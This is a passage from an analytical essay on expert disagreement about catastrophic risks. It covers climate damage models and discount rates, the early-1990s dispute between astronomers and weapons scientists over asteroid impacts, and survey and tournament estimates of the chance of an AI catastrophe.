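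Keen and his coauthors' most damaging charge, which anyone can check against the source, is that Nordhaus misreported a 2008 review by Timothy Lenton and others. Nordhaus cited the review to justify a smooth damage function, writing that it had found no critical threshold with a time horizon under 300 years until warming reached 3°C. In fact, the review named Arctic summer sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet as the greatest threats, with thresholds between 0.5 and 2°C. The 300 years was the minimum time Greenland's ice sheet would take to melt, not the time before melting became inevitable. Lenton is one of Keen's coauthors, so he has a stake in the argument, but he is also well placed to say what his own review meant.

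Nordhaus allowed for one threshold, the collapse of the Atlantic current that carries warm water north. He assumed it would cost 25 percent of world output, which he later raised to 30 percent, and gave it a 0.6 percent chance at 3°C of warming. Even at this probability, it made up about half of the total damage he estimated at 3°C. When other researchers put climate scientists' estimates of such thresholds into DICE, the social cost of carbon rose more than eightfold, so much of the disagreement is about the probabilities of a few events that nobody has observed.

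Keen and colleagues blame economists' training for their acceptance of weak assumptions. Milton Friedman taught that a theory should be judged by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions. That standard is reasonable for a theory of prices, which new data can refute within months, but a bad forecast of life at 6°C of warming would be refuted too late. The group of economists estimating climate damage was also small. Richard Tol, one of them, warned that they knew one another well and might be subject to "group-think, peer pressure, and self-censoring".

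These criticisms show that low estimates, such as a loss of 8 percent, are poorly supported, but not that the true loss is 80 percent. Keen has also spent much of his career attacking mainstream economics, and would gain standing if one of its best-known models failed.

Some economists who model tipping points have replied to a narrower version of this criticism. Simon Dietz and colleagues had calculated that tipping points would reduce consumption by about 1.4 percent at 6°C of warming. In *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*, Keen, Lenton and colleagues objected that this made no sense, since the Earth was last that warm about 40 million years ago. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Keen et al* that the 1.4 percent was only the extra damage from tipping points, and that the total damage from warming would be much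 larger.

Dietz and colleagues agreed that their numbers were probably too low, because nobody had yet modelled some of the thresholds or the connections between them. They also raised the question of whether warming lowers output in a particular year or slows growth permanently, which matters more than any single threshold. If all the damage fell on growth, the social cost of carbon would be almost 100 times their main estimate. They thought the latest evidence was against this extreme case, but three quarters of Howard and Sylvan's respondents thought climate change was likely to slow growth at least somewhat.

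### What a future loss is worth today

Experts who agree about the damage can still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it, because most of it lies in the future. Economists convert a future loss into today's money with a discount rate r, which they often calculate with the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg.

Here δ (delta) is the rate at which we discount people's well-being only because they live later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. Growth therefore lowers the value of an extra dollar by about ηg a year, and the formula adds δ to this.

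Nordhaus chose very different values from Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006. The last column shows what a loss of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth today, which is $1 trillion divided by (1 + r)¹⁰⁰.

| Economist | δ | η | g | r | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

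The results differ by a factor of 53 for the same loss. Only g, the growth rate, is a forecast. If Stern had used Nordhaus's figure for growth, his rate would have been 2.1 percent and the loss would have been worth $125 billion. The different growth forecasts therefore account for a factor of two, and the choices of δ and η account for the remaining factor of about 26.

Stern thought it wrong to value people less because they are born later. He set δ, the rate at which future welfare is discounted, slightly above zero only because humanity might not survive. His 0.1 percent a year implies nearly a 10 percent chance of extinction in a century, so his calculation about carbon depends on an estimate of existential risk based on little more than judgement. Nordhaus chose parameter values that together matched the returns people earn on investments. He reasoned that if a fund pays 5.5 percent,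 investing in it would leave our descendants richer than making climate cuts that return less. His values partly describe how people behave, so he would not accept that the whole factor of 26 comes from a moral disagreement.

American governments have also chosen different assumptions. The first Trump administration put the social cost of carbon at roughly $1 to $7 a ton, counting only harm within the United States and discounting at 3 or 7 percent. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put it at $190, counting harm worldwide and discounting at about 2 percent. The science had advanced by then, but much of the increase came from decisions about whose losses to count and how heavily to discount them.

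Roughgarden and Schneider compared the effects of facts and values in an early version of DICE. Replacing Nordhaus's damage function with the natural scientists' made the optimal carbon tax about six times as high. Starting from the average of all the experts' best guesses, halving δ, the rate of pure time preference, from 3 to 1.5 percent increased the recommended emissions cuts more than switching to the experts' high damage estimates did. An economist could therefore justify a strict policy either by expecting severe damage or by caring more about the future.

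An expert who expects a climate catastrophe should use a lower discount rate than one who expects steady growth, even if they share the same ethics. If warming leaves people in 2125 poorer than we are, consumption growth (g) is negative, and the Ramsey rule gives their losses more weight.

Frikk Nesje and colleagues asked philosophers about discounting and compared their answers with those of economists. They reported in *Nature Climate Change* in 2023 that the two professions supported similar climate policy paths for different reasons. Under the Ramsey rule, different moral assumptions can produce the same discount rate. With 2 percent growth, the rate is 2 percent whether δ is 0 and η is 1, or δ is 1 percent and η is a half. Howard and Sylvan report that the median rate in two recent surveys of economists was also 2 percent. Experts may therefore be able to agree on a policy without settling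 their moral differences.

### Weitzman's unbounded tails

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that the search for a best estimate of the damage might be misguided. Scientists have no experience of extreme warming to help them estimate its probability. In his model, this uncertainty gives the distribution of possible losses a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size increases. The model also assumes that the harm to a person's well-being grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. If harm grows faster than probability shrinks, the expected harm is infinite, however mild the most likely outcome.

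A hypothetical expert in Pindyck's paper shows how easily this can happen. The expert gives a 75 percent chance that climate change will reduce output by no more than 2 percent within 50 years, and only a 4 percent chance that it will halve output. Let z be the fraction of output lost, and let φ = −ln(1 − z). When η is 1, φ is also the loss of well-being. Pindyck fitted a fat-tailed curve to the expert's answers, in which the chance that φ exceeds x is

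0.0305 × (x + 0.0098)⁻⁰·⁷⁷⁴.

The average of φ is infinite whenever the exponent lies between −1 and 0, as it does here. The curve also implies almost a 1 percent chance of losing 99 percent of the world's output, which the expert never suggested.

The main objection is that the infinity comes from the assumption that harm has no limit. Pindyck and Nordhaus both made versions of this argument in 2011. If we cap losses on the fitted curve at 99 percent, the expected harm is equivalent to a guaranteed loss of 13 percent of output. Raising the cap to 99.9999 percent increases this to only 18 percent. The infinity therefore depends on outcomes in which less than a millionth of the economy survives, and it makes little sense to let differences between such outcomes decide the price of carbon.

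A weaker version of Weitzman's point still holds. Without the fitted tail, the expert's answers are equivalent to a guaranteed loss of only 6 percent, so the tail more than doubles the expected harm even with a sensible limit. But we can't tell from the answers whether the tail is fat, because they only cover losses of up to half of output. Pandemics and nuclear war may have fat tails too, and a society cannot spend everything it has on preventing each of them.

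### Money, attention and official panels

Fossil-fuel companies have an incentive to play down the harm from warming. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues examined warming forecasts that Exxon scientists made between 1977 and 2003, and reported in *Science* in 2023 that 63 to 83 percent had proved accurate. In public the company stressed how uncertain the science was, so its interests seem to have affected what it told people much more than what its scientists believed.

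The historian Benjamin Franta has described how oil companies also paid economic consultants for decades to estimate the cost of climate policies, often without counting the benefits of less warming. Leaving out those benefits can make a study misleading even if everything in it is accurate. This history is not evidence that industry money produced the low damage estimates in academic models, which Keen and colleagues blame on method and conformity.

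High estimates also bring attention and influence. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, reported in *Nature* that climate change would make incomes 19 percent lower by about 2050 than they would be without it, whatever happened to emissions in the meantime. News outlets around the world covered the paper, and a network of central banks used it to test how banks would cope with climate change.

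Other researchers then found that excluding Uzbekistan, whose data were faulty, cut the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions from 62 to 23 percent. A separate critique argued that the paper had understated its uncertainty. Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper in December 2025 because the changes were too extensive for a correction. Their revised estimate of the loss for 2050 was 17 percent, slightly lower than before, but with a wider margin of error.

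An alarming result may have received less scrutiny than a reassuring one would have, though one case can't show this. It matters more that one of the critics who found the error was Solomon Hsiang, an economist who had himself published high estimates of climate damage, including a 2015 projection of a 23 percent loss by 2100. Researchers who cared only about raising alarm would have had little reason to correct this paper. But Hsiang also had an interest in the correction, because removing Uzbekistan brought a rival's figure into line with his own.

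Governments can influence an assessment by choosing the experts who write it. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a review of the effects of greenhouse gases by John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, who had previously run an oilfield services company, selected the five researchers. All of them were already known for doubting mainstream assessments of climate change. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but concluded that the economic damage seemed smaller than commonly believed and that aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good.

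More than 85 scientists responded in September with a review of over 400 pages, accusing the panel of selective citation and many errors. The same month, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the evidence of harm to Americans' health and welfare was beyond scientific dispute.

A panel of known sceptics would probably have written a sceptical report whether or not the evidence supported one, so its conclusion alone should hardly change anyone's mind. The same is true of a verdict from scientists who volunteered to rebut the report. Readers learn more from the specific errors those scientists listed, which they can check against the papers the panel cited. The National Academies' conclusion carries more weight than either because its members had not come together to attack or defend a position, although the Academies also had to choose whom to appoint.

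American law requires federal advisory committees to be balanced and to meet in public. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Department of Energy had broken this law, but the ruling had little effect on policy. The EPA had cited the department's panel when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. That finding was the legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles. When the EPA completed the repeal in February 2026, it relied mainly on the argument that Congress had never given it the power to set such limits. Environmental groups have challenged the repeal in court. The White House had already told agencies in May 2025 to stop estimating the social cost of carbon unless a law required it, so agencies no longer need to estimate climate damage for most new federal rules.

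## Astronomers and weapons scientists on asteroid impact

In 1991 the US Congress asked NASA for a plan to find asteroids that might hit the Earth, and for an analysis of how to stop one. David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, chaired the group that planned the search, known as Spaceguard. John Rather of NASA headquarters invited many of his former colleagues from the nuclear weapons laboratories to a workshop on defences at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in January 1992, and added a few astronomers at the last minute. The two groups disagreed about which asteroids were dangerous. Later observations settled much of that question, while similar questions about laboratory pandemics and climate damage are still largely open.

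*Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception Workshop* (Canavan, Solem and Rather, 1993) records the technologies that the participants considered. The fullest account of how they argued comes from the astronomers' side. When Edward Teller died, Morrison (2003) published notes that he and another astronomer, Clark Chapman, had written for an unpublished book. Teller, the physicist often called the father of the hydrogen bomb, had dominated the workshop. Readers can check the notes' claims about asteroids against other evidence, but the claims about the weapons scientists' motives and manners are harder to check, and the astronomers were hardly neutral.

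### Wood's four-metre asteroids

The meeting began with a report by Lowell Wood, a protégé of Teller at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and two colleagues. Wood, Hyde and Ishikawa (1990), in *Cosmic Bombardment II*, started from an estimate that 800 asteroids at least 1 km wide cross the Earth's orbit. They assumed that the number N of asteroids at least D kilometres wide follows an inverse square law:

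N = 800 / D².

This implies that there are 50 million asteroids at least 4 metres wide. If a 1 km asteroid hits the Earth every 100,000 years, as they estimated, one of 4 metres or more hits every year or two. They calculated that a 4-metre asteroid would explode with the force of 7,000 tons of TNT and destroy most buildings within 1.3 km. They put the average damage from all such small asteroids at $60 million a year, including the lost earnings of people killed.

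According to Morrison, Wood's estimate also meant hundreds of deaths a year. The 1990 report gives no death toll, but its figures imply about 270 deaths a year. Damage of $60 million corresponds to about 30 square kilometres of destruction a year, and the calculation spreads 4.6 billion people evenly over the Earth's surface, at nine per square kilometre.

Even 100 deaths a year would mean 10,000 in a century, and nothing like that has happened. *Planetary Defence* (Byers and Boley, 2023) describes a 2013 explosion over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk as the first confirmed impact in recorded history to injure a significant number of people. A single century's death toll may be a poor guide to the average, since one strike on a large city might account for most of the deaths in a thousand years. But Wood's figures also imply roughly twenty explosions on land every century, each flattening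 buildings for more than a kilometre around, and people would have noticed those even if nobody had died.

The astronomers' explanation was that the atmosphere stops small asteroids. Wood and his colleagues had chosen 4 metres as their lower limit because a rock of that size has about as much mass per square centimetre as the air it must pass through. They therefore expected such a rock to carry much of its energy down to where people live. This reasoning applies to a rock that stays in one piece, but the National Academies' *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023) notes that spacecraft routinely detect small asteroids breaking up at high altitude, and that the vast majority are harmless. The fragments run into more air than an intact rock would, so they lose their energy sooner.

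Wood's estimate of how often asteroids arrive was much better. His formula predicts one at least 20 metres wide about every 40 years, and Byers and Boley say that asteroids the size of the Chelyabinsk one, about 19 metres wide, arrive once every few decades. The Chelyabinsk asteroid released the energy of 500,000 tons of TNT about 30 km above the ground. The explosion broke windows, caused minor structural damage and sent over 1,000 people to hospital, most of them cut by glass. The rule in Wood's report predicts that an explosion of that energy would instead destroy most buildings within about 5 km.

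The astronomers had gone slightly too far in the other direction. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic wrote in *The Impact Hazard* (1993) that there was "virtually no risk" from impacts of less than 10 megatons (10 million tons of TNT). (Slovic also helped to run the toxicologist surveys.) The Chelyabinsk explosion had a twentieth of that energy and injured a thousand people in one city, but that toll is much closer to no risk than to hundreds of deaths every year.

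### Did missile defence set the size of the threat?

Some of the astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that Wood's asteroids were about as big as an intercontinental ballistic missile. *Brilliant Pebbles Returns* (2005) describes him as a long-time advocate of space-based missile defence, particularly Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to shoot down missiles from orbit. His asteroid report proposed putting a dozen interceptors in orbit, each unfolding an umbrella of tungsten rods in the asteroid's path. The report includes the joke that at least the asteroid would not try to dodge, and compares the interceptors with those of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme nicknamed Star Wars.

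The scientists' employers also needed work. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who wrote a book about Livermore, told the Center for Public Integrity in 2013 that the laboratories' interest in asteroids was "a response to the loss of the weapons lab mission" at the end of the Cold War. People at the workshop had already made the same accusation. Time's *Look Out*, written in early 1993, reports leaks to the press claiming that Star Wars scientists were using asteroids to save their jobs.

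The timing fits less well than Gusterson suggests. Wood's coauthor Rod Hyde wrote a first paper on asteroid defence in March 1984, when the laboratories still had plenty of Cold War work. The 4-metre limit also matches the size of a missile only loosely, since a Minuteman is about 18 metres long and less than 2 metres wide. The limit came from a crude calculation based on the mass of the atmosphere, which did not depend on missiles.

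Wood and his colleagues also weakened their case by using his inverse square law to estimate the number of metre-sized asteroids, even though one line of evidence implied more than twenty times as many. We would not expect this from people who were simply inflating the threat. Their plan also did not need nuclear explosives, which a bomb laboratory was best placed to supply.

Intellectual background explains the mistake better than dishonesty does. To estimate the blast, Wood and his colleagues used a standard manual on nuclear weapons and assumed that each asteroid would explode at the height where it did the most damage. A military planner can choose that height for a bomb, but an asteroid explodes wherever the air breaks it up. Someone who had spent years on bombs and interceptors might not have thought to question the assumption. An incentive could still have led to ordinary motivated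 reasoning afterwards, by giving the group little reason to ask why the predicted explosions were missing from the historical record.

The astronomers thought the mistake persisted partly because of deference to Teller. In their account, Rather once broke off mid-sentence and apologised because Teller seemed to want to speak. Morrison and Gene Shoemaker, a founder of planetary geology, told the first session that small asteroids do not get through the atmosphere. Nobody asked a question, and most of the weapons scientists then described ways to shoot down 4-metre asteroids. They would discuss alternatives only in private.

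This is plausible, but a more mundane explanation is that the speakers had presumably prepared their talks before they heard the astronomers and had little time to revise them. The account of outward unanimity also conflicts with Time, which calls the proceedings tumultuous and says the idea of keeping powerful nuclear missiles ready unsettled many participants. Teller's presence may have discouraged questions about Wood's asteroids without preventing an argument about bombs. The notes are also openly partisan about character, describing Shoemaker as a friendly man in informal clothes and Teller as a formal European professor whom people treated with awe or perhaps fear.

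### What Teller conceded

Within months Teller had changed his mind. By the spring of 1992, when he and Morrison gave consecutive lectures at a conference, he accepted that small asteroids were not a problem and that somebody should survey the large ones. At first he wanted to search from orbit with Star Wars technology, but by January 1993 he apparently accepted that telescopes on the ground would be more cost-effective. In a talk at Livermore in 1995 he used the Spaceguard group's impact frequencies and its threshold of about 1 km for a worldwide disaster.

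Agreement was easier because the question had a checkable answer and both groups accepted the same physics. Teller also lost little by the concession, since tungsten rods might have been enough for a 4-metre rock, while large asteroids gave him a better argument for nuclear explosives. At Los Alamos he had already suggested that the largest asteroids might require a bomb a million times more powerful than any in existence.

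In April 1993 Pete Worden, a US Air Force colonel, brought astronomers, American and Russian weapons scientists and critics of Star Wars to Erice, in Sicily. They agreed that the asteroid threat was real and that the world needed a survey like Spaceguard. Edward Teller still wanted to practise deflecting real asteroids with nuclear explosives. He argued that nobody could learn to do it in an emergency, and that governments would need years to agree on using such devices in space. Most of the others wanted to say explicitly that they opposed experiments for the time being.

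After a heated argument, the astronomers and weapons scientists settled on a statement that "many of us" believed construction and testing "may be deferred because technology systems will improve", unless a specific threat appeared. According to Morrison, "many" meant nearly everyone except Teller. Worden, a military officer, was among those who disagreed with Teller, so the division was not simply between astronomers and the military.

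Teller and Morrison then wrote a chapter together for a scientific book on the impact hazard. Teller wanted to experiment on asteroids passing close to the Earth, where people could easily watch. Morrison pointed out that debris from a shattered asteroid could return to threaten the planet, and his view prevailed in the chapter. Teller still added a sentence in his own name urging that experiments start without delay, and in his 2001 memoirs he again recommended experimenting on asteroids that pass between the Earth and the Moon.

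By 2013 the leading American advocate of nuclear deflection was David Dearborn, a weapons designer at Livermore, who said that existing bombs were powerful enough. The geophysicist Jay Melosh replied that large asteroids would need new and bigger bombs, and preferred to ram smaller asteroids with a spacecraft. Melosh had helped to run a mission that rammed a comet in 2005, so each man favoured the method he knew best. Both served on a National Research Council panel which, according to the Center for Public Integrity, called nuclear explosives a last resort but the only option for very large objects found late. Green judges in *Planetary Defense* that most scientists now accept them as the best or only option in extreme cases.

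In September 2022 NASA showed that ramming an asteroid can work by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, which is about 160 metres wide. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. Teller was right that practice would be useful, but there was time, as his opponents had argued, to develop a method that didn't need a nuclear explosion.

### Sagan and Teller

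The astronomer Carl Sagan had opposed Teller for a decade over missile defence and nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the Earth and ruin harvests. But they nearly agreed about asteroids. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) expected objects at least 1.5 km wide to cause a global catastrophe about once every 500,000 years. In a 1995 talk, Teller estimated that objects of a kilometre or more would cause a worldwide disaster once in a million years. These estimates differ by a factor of two, a much smaller gap than in the disagreements over laboratory pandemics.

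They also agreed that astronomers should search for dangerous asteroids, but Sagan opposed building a defence in advance. He and Steven Ostro, an asteroid specialist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argued that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Sagan called this the deflection dilemma, and the survey would make it worse. With only about 100 large asteroids known, one suitable for misuse would pass perhaps once a century, but an attacker with a catalogue of all 2,000 or so might find one within a few years. They calculated that explosions totalling 60 megatons could put the asteroid 1991 OA on course for the Earth in 2070.

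Their figures allow a rough test of the argument. They put the chance of a civilisation-disrupting impact at about 1 in 5,000 per century. Most of the danger comes from asteroids, which a survey would probably find decades before an impact, leaving time to build a defence. Building one early would help mainly against comets, which can arrive with only a few months' warning and might make up a quarter of the hazard, or 1 in 20,000 per century. If having the technology raised the chance of a deliberate impact of the same size by more than 1 in 20,000 per century, building it early would make people less safe. This assumes that the defence would work against comets, and Sagan and Ostro doubted that anyone could afford a system that did.

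Nobody can measure the chance of deliberate misuse. Sagan and Ostro thought it was "probably much higher" than the natural risk, and mentioned Hitler, Stalin and religious fanatics. Teller had told the Los Alamos workshop that scientists could pursue technology "in the confidence that people will use it properly". His example was nuclear weapons, which were Sagan's main reason for worry. Sagan and Teller had similar facts about asteroids, but they made different recommendations because they had opposite worldviews about people.

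Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* takes a more relaxed view than Sagan did. One good reason for this view is that a government with 60 megatons of bombs to spare could use them directly on its enemies within an hour, whereas a diverted asteroid might take years to arrive and could kill the attackers too. This should deter a government that wants to win a war, but not someone who wants to kill people indiscriminately, which was the case Sagan and Ostro had in mind. Open Forum's *Planet wars* raised the dilemma again over DART, even though DART carried no explosives.

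Sagan's and Teller's conclusions also suited their existing interests. Morrison writes in *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth* that Sagan saw the hazard as a reason to explore space and Teller saw it as a reason to build bigger nuclear bombs. Sagan was amused to be on the same side as Teller, but Teller refused to meet him or write a chapter with him.

### What the astronomers had to gain

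The astronomers who were suspicious of the weapons scientists also had interests of their own. In *Colliding Worlds*, Mellor (2007), who studies science communication, argues that a small group of astronomers gained a more important role for their science by promoting the impact threat. They met repeatedly with Star Wars scientists despite their worries about weapons in space. She thinks stories in which technology saves the world drew them towards military solutions, and that their work helped to make war in space seem legitimate.

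The money at stake gives her argument some support. The Spaceguard group wanted six new telescopes, which *Time* estimated would cost $50 million, plus $10 million to $15 million a year to run. Astronomers also publicised the threat with vivid comparisons. In *Beware bolts from the blue*, Ball reported Chapman and Morrison's claim that impacts were a greater threat than grizzly bears, fireworks accidents or terrorist bombs.

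Each group also thought the greatest danger came from the kind of object its own equipment could handle. The weapons scientists, who had interceptors, worried about rocks that appear a few hours before impact, while the astronomers worried about objects large enough for their telescopes to find years ahead. The Spaceguard group rejected a proposal to search for small asteroids with orbiting sensors and lasers, calling it unnecessary, prohibitively expensive and probably futile. Much of the money for this bigger programme would probably have gone to the weapons laboratories, so the group's decision may not have been as disinterested as it looks.

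The best reply to Mellor is that the astronomers asked for a survey that could show they had exaggerated, which counts against the idea that they needed the threat to stay large. If the telescopes found no large asteroid on course for the Earth, the threat that had justified them would visibly shrink. The astronomers also showed at Erice that they could work with weapons scientists without adopting their plans, when they refused to endorse nuclear tests. In the United States, a civilian office at NASA now coordinates the work, which an astronomer at Lowell Observatory says "demilitarizes our activity". But civilians can still make a military project look respectable, so these points do not answer all of Mellor's argument.

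### How the survey lowered the risk

Early estimates of the hazard were extremely uncertain. In *Risk to Civilization*, Chapman and Morrison describe a 1981 workshop at which some participants put the chance of an impact destroying civilisation at about 1 in 100,000 a year, but thought it could conceivably be as high as 1 in 3,000 or as low as 1 in 10 million. By the early 1990s, the Spaceguard group's *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts* described the estimated number of globally dangerous objects as reliable to within a factor of two, although the damage they would do was less certain.

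In *Nature* in 1994, Chapman and Morrison estimated a person's lifetime chance of dying in an impact. Ball reported it as about the same as the chance of dying in an air crash, which The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* puts at 1 in 20,000. The same page reprints Chapman and Morrison's table but gives 1 in 40,000 for impacts. Sagan and Ostro expected 1.5 billion deaths every 500,000 years, an average of 3,000 a year. For the population of the time, that is a chance of about 1 in 27,000 over a 70-year life, which falls between the other two figures.

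Almost all of that average came from rare catastrophes, so it depended on large asteroids that nobody had found. When astronomers find one and calculate that it will miss the Earth for the next century, they can remove it from the sum. About 100 of an estimated 2,000 kilometre-sized asteroids were known in 1994. By 2002, according to NOIRLab, astronomers had found more than 600, and had lowered the estimated total to 1,000. The latest figures come from Aerospace America's *Green Planetary Defense* (2026):

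| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Estimated number | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 m | 20,000 years | 25,000 | 43% |
| 1 km | 700,000 years | 900 | 95% |
| 10 km | 100 million years | 4 | About 100% |

Kilometre-sized asteroids hit the Earth once every 700,000 years on average, so the chance of an impact in a given century would be 1 in 7,000 if astronomers had found none of them. They have found 95 percent, and the National Academies reported in 2023 that none of those was a current threat. If the remaining 5 percent are as likely to hit as the average asteroid of that size, the chance is now about 1 in 140,000 per century.

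The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) cites an estimate by the astronomer Alan Harris of 91 deaths a year from asteroids. In a population of 6.8 billion, that is a lifetime chance of dying of about 1 in a million, at least 25 times lower than the figures from 1994. The estimate fell because astronomers had learned where most of the large asteroids were going. The National Academies called the new estimate an upper bound, because it assumes that a fairly small asteroid could cause a global catastrophe.

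The comparison somewhat overstates the survey's effect, because the 1994 figures included comets and Harris's estimate covers only asteroids. If comets made up a quarter of the original hazard, cataloguing asteroids could not have reduced the total by more than a factor of four. Astronomers cannot catalogue most of these comets in advance, because they come from far beyond the planets and many have never passed the Earth in recorded history.

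Having found the large asteroids, astronomers have also turned their attention to smaller ones. More than 14,000 asteroids of 140 metres or more remain undiscovered, and one of them could devastate a region. Smaller objects were always more numerous, and it makes sense to look for the most dangerous ones first, so the shift need not mean that astronomers needed a new threat, as a sceptic might say. Astronomers have largely come to agree with Teller, who complained in 1995 that an asteroid 100 metres wide would arrive without any warning.

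### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The estimated chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth can change within months, as it did for 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that astronomers discovered in December 2024. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) gives its initial chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 as 1.3 percent. According to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026), the estimate peaked at 3.1 percent in early 2025, and by the end of that February astronomers had ruled out an impact. By then, the International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories around the world, had issued its first threat notice.

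Good estimates of an impact probability often more than double and then fall to zero, even when experts have not exaggerated the danger. A few weeks of observations cannot determine an orbit exactly, so astronomers calculate a range of places where the asteroid might be on the date of the possible impact. Suppose the range is a line 980,000 km long that passes through the Earth, and every point on it is equally likely. The Earth is 12,742 km wide and covers 1.3 percent of the line. If better observations shorten the line to 410,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3.1 percent, although nobody has found any new danger. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the probability falls to zero.

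The rise was not very surprising. If astronomers' probabilities are accurate, 1.3 percent of asteroids initially given a 1.3 percent chance of impact will hit the Earth. Among those whose probability later reaches 3.1 percent, about 3.1 percent will hit. So up to 42 percent of the original group (1.3 divided by 3.1) could reach the higher figure, and nearly all of those that did would still miss.

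The Moon remained a possible target, with a 4.3 percent probability of impact on the same date, 22 December 2032. Astronomers had widely assumed that they could not see the asteroid again until 2028, but an international team identified two brief opportunities to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports that those observations reduced the uncertainty in the asteroid's 2032 position by a factor of more than 30. It should pass 22,900 km from the centre of the Moon, give or take 800 km. NASA announced on 5 March 2026 that the asteroid would miss the Moon, so it now poses no risk to either the Earth or the Moon in 2032.

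Astronomers used one of the world's most sought-after telescopes to rule out a 4.3 percent chance of an asteroid hitting the Moon. If they had wanted public attention, they could have left that estimate in place for two more years. The scare has still been useful to people who want stronger defences. Kendal and colleagues say it highlighted the need for ready-to-use international agreements. One of them, the physicist Philip Lubin, belonged to a team that had proposed vaporising asteroids with a six-mile-wide array of lasers. His interest in such a project is a reason to check the case for lasers carefully, but it has less bearing on the case for agreements, because governments would have to decide who may deflect an asteroid whatever the method.

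## Why forecasters and specialists disagree about AI catastrophe

Astronomers settled much of the argument about asteroids by finding them with telescopes, but experts on AI are mostly arguing about machines that nobody has built yet. These experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from near zero to near certainty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts it below 1 percent.

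### Estimates from surveys and a tournament

Both men are known partly for holding these views, so surveys are a better guide to what most specialists think. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises a survey of AI experts that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked them how likely it is that, by 2100, there will be an AI catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The median answer was 2 percent if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and 10 percent if it can by then match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. Two experts could therefore agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and still give estimates that differ by a factor of five, because one expects faster progress.

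*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), an older and much larger survey, used a different outcome. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. In 2023, 1,321 of them estimated the chance, with no time limit, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question, and the median before the event was between 40 and 60 percent. AI had advanced in the meantime, but people who attend an event about extinction are also likely to be more worried about it than most researchers.

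The most detailed comparison of specialists with other forecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They debated their forecasts in writing, and the organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. The medians for AI in the table come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

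| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
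| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

In the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Experts also gave higher estimates for extinction from nuclear weapons or disease, but the gap was much wider for AI. A general difference in outlook could explain why experts were more worried about all three risks, but not why the gap was widest for AI. Selection may account for some of the remaining gap, since the experts included think-tank researchers who had chosen to work on existential risk.

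### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

After four months of debate, the two groups still disagreed almost as much as before. When the institute published the results in July 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other topics. By then the institute had run a second study, on AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

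The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all given AI less than a 1 percent chance of causing extinction in the tournament. The organisers expected the eleven members of the "concerned" group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that would keep either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

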